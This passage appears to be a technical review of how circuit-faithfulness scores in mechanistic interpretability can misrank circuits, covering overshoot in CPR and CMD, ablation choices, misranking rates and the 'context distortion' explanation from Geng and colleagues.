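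Vaidyanathan and colleagues made this comparison for the whole-component circuits that came with the Matryoshka paper. They compared these with circuits from their own method, which learns which sets of components do the most damage when patched together. Over twelve combinations of model and task, the average CMD was 0.92 for the Matryoshka circuits and 0.24 for their own (1 − CMD added up to 1.0 and 9.1). The Matryoshka circuits therefore had a worse CMD than the random baseline in the table, although that baseline used edges rather than whole components. They had a better CPR than the competing circuits, mostly because of overshoot.

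The Matryoshka paper itself points out that overshoot at some sizes can cancel shortfalls at others, and that large circuits dominate CPR. They also dominate CMD. In either summary, the circuit with 50% of the edges gets 40% of the weight, while the five circuits with up to 2% of the edges together get 3.4%. A method could fail on all five with little effect on its score, yet Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with only 1–2% of the edges.

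Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose spacing circuit sizes logarithmically and capping F at 1. They give two curves for subject-verb agreement in a Qwen model. In one, the smallest circuits already recover much of the behaviour. In the other, F stays at zero until the circuits include about 1% of the components, then rises above 1. The late-rising curve scores higher on CPR, 1.01 to 0.94, but the early-rising one scores higher on the new summary, 0.76 to 0.59. The cap removes the reward for overshoot but doesn't penalise it. On this summary the Matryoshka circuits again beat the other method's on MIB, because their curves rise earlier.

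They also check whether a circuit is specific to its task by taking its necessity score and subtracting the average damage that ablating it does to other tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG was among the best methods for necessity on four of five tasks, but its score after the subtraction was negative on three. Its top-ranked heads were often the same from task to task.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

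Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the score on pairs of circuits instead of whole methods. They call a pair misranked if the two circuits have the same size and the score prefers the one that reproduces the model's answers less well on held-out prompts. In symbols, for a better circuit B and a worse circuit W,

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Here F is the negative of the KL divergence between the model and the circuit, averaged over 100 prompts, rather than a percentage. A higher F still means a closer match. Q is the share of another 100 prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, even when that answer is wrong. For greater-than comparisons, Q is instead how often the circuit gives a valid later year. Geng and colleagues always measured Q with resample ablation, using three replacement prompts for each test prompt, but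 they measured F with resample, mean and zero ablation.

Four of the fourteen tasks (indirect object identification, greater-than comparisons, docstrings and acronyms) have circuits that researchers had found by hand in trained language models. The other ten come from InterpBench, where the mechanism is known. InterpBench specifies components rather than edges, so Geng and colleagues kept every edge leaving a specified component. For one task, this turned 30 listed edges into 587. The converted circuit gives the same outputs as the original, but it probably contains many edges that the mechanism doesn't need.

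To test the score without a search method, they edited these reference circuits by replacing some of the edges (or heads, for acronyms) with the same number from outside the circuit. They replaced either one edge or head, or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the circuit. They made up to 30 random versions at each size and kept them all, whatever their scores. For the indirect-object task, this produced 180 circuits and 16,110 pairs of circuits.

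They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned mask 30 times each on every task, and compared circuits found by the same method. The table shows how often KL divergence misranked a pair of circuits in the four language-model tasks.

| Circuits compared | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited, greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
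| Edited, docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Edited, acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Found by a learned mask | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

With resample ablation, the score misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs of edited circuits and 13.2–24.4% of pairs of discovered circuits. The rate is higher for discovered circuits partly because they are more alike. The edited indirect-object circuits agree with the model on between about half and nearly all of the answers, so most pairs are easy to order. Among the circuits with only one edge replaced, which all agree with the model about 99% of the time, the score misranked 26% of pairs. EAP-IG has the highest misranking rate in the table, and its circuits for the indirect-object task agree with the model 98% of the time on average.

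On the greater-than task, the rate rose from 4.4% with resample ablation to 53.4% with zero ablation, slightly worse than chance. Miller and colleagues had shown that the ablation method changes a circuit's score, and here it also changes which circuit looks better. Using logit difference instead of KL divergence lowered the 53.4% to 25%, but on the indirect-object task it raised the zero-ablation rate from 19.5% to 79%. Agreement between measures doesn't guarantee the right choice either, since KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit higher in 8% of comparisons between discovered circuits on the language-model tasks.

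### How much a misranking costs

These rates count every reversal, however small. The next table shows how much worse the preferred circuit was, in percentage points of Q, for the misranked pairs in the four language-model tasks.

| Circuits | Ablation | Median loss | Share of misrankings that lose at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Resample | 1.0 | 12% |
| Edited | Mean | 3.0 | 38% |
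| Edited | Zero | 14.1 | 65% |
| Discovered | Resample | 0.7 | 4% |
| Discovered | Mean | 1.0 | 9% |
| Discovered | Zero | 1.7 | 23% |

Most of these tasks have 100 test prompts with three replacements each, which makes 300 answers per circuit. A loss of 0.7 points is about two of those answers, a difference that could easily reverse on new prompts. A typical misranking between discovered circuits under resample ablation is therefore close to a tie, and some of the 13.2–24.4% is probably noise.

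The extreme cases are much worse, and most of them involve zero ablation. On one InterpBench task, zero ablation misranked 129 of the 180 comparisons between the reference circuit and an edited one, with an average loss of 61 points. Resample ablation misranked 81 such comparisons across all fourteen tasks, each with a loss of less than five points. Resampling is therefore unlikely to rank a much worse circuit above a good reference. It is less reliable for choosing between two imperfect circuits, since it misranked 333 pairs of edited circuits in the language-model tasks with losses of five points or more.

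### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute this to "context distortion". The components that remain in a circuit still compute normally, but some of their inputs have been replaced with values from another prompt, averages or zeros. One circuit may score higher than another because these replacements disrupt it less, even if it reproduces the model's answers less well. This differs from the cancelling ablations in the previous section, where the removals offset one another, but both problems come from running a circuit under conditions that never occur in the intact model.

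To test this, the researchers selected 100 pairs of circuits in which KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher on both sets of prompts. Each pair had a gap in Q of at least 0.5 points, and the pairs included comparisons with reference circuits. They then chose some of the components that receive replaced inputs and, wherever a circuit had excluded those inputs, restored them to their values in the intact model without changing the circuits themselves. A restoration counted as a success if it made KL divergence rank the better circuit higher on the first set of prompts, and restoring the same places also did so on the held-out set.

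They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, ten each at 80%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the eligible components. At least one restoration succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. Restoring 80% of the components worked for 92 pairs, and restoring 5% worked for 60. At the 5% level, a typical successful restoration involved the inputs to a single component.

This shows that replaced inputs can decide which of two circuits scores higher, but not that context distortion explains 96% of misrankings. The researchers chose the cases to cover all the tasks and methods, and they left out near-ties and reversals that disappeared on the second set of prompts. They also needed only one success in up to 50 attempts. With a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt, 50 independent attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. Testing on held-out prompts rules out restorations that work only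 on the original prompts, but it doesn't correct for the number of attempts.

The most useful control to add would be the same search on pairs that the score had ranked correctly. If restoring signals reversed those rankings just as often, the experiment would show that the rankings are fragile, but not that the altered context favours worse circuits. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no matched random controls and did not test whether the particular locations matter. They also warn that the restored signals may contain information the circuit could not have computed, so they don't propose restoration as a new way to score circuits.

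### Which circuit is better

The argument depends on Q, which has two weaknesses as a standard. The first is that Q is itself measured under ablation. When F also uses resample ablation, both measures run the circuit in the same kind of altered context, so any disagreement must involve the different prompts or the difference between counting answers and comparing probabilities. When F uses zero ablation, a misranking may show only that zero and resample ablation favour different circuits. The restoration test doesn't settle this, because the researchers did not remeasure Q after restoring the signals.

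The second weakness is that Q counts answers and ignores probabilities. In an invented example, a model slightly prefers "Mary" to "John".

| | "Mary" | "John" | KL divergence from the model | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| Circuit A | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.03 | No |
| Circuit B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.31 | Yes |

If every prompt were like this one, Q would be 0% for A and 100% for B, and preferring A would count as a misranking. But A's probabilities are much closer to the model's, and someone trying to explain why the model's prediction is so uncertain would have good reason to choose A.

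Geng and colleagues accept that the two measures need not agree. They reply that Q tests whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on new prompts, which is one requirement of recovering a mechanism. A circuit could meet this requirement with the wrong mechanism, so they claim only that the score fails to rank circuits by behaviour. In support of Q, they report that it is high for circuits known or believed to be right (97–100% for the InterpBench references and 99% for the indirect-object circuit). It also generally falls as they replace more of a reference circuit. For the indirect-object task, it drops to 87% with a tenth of the edges replaced and 53% with half.

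This is good evidence that large differences in Q are meaningful, so the misrankings that lose 20 or 60 points are real failures of the score. It is much weaker evidence for differences of one or two answers, which make up many of the reversals. Q is also questionable on the docstring task, where the published circuit agrees with the model only 34% of the time and the circuits found by three of the four search methods agree slightly more often on average.
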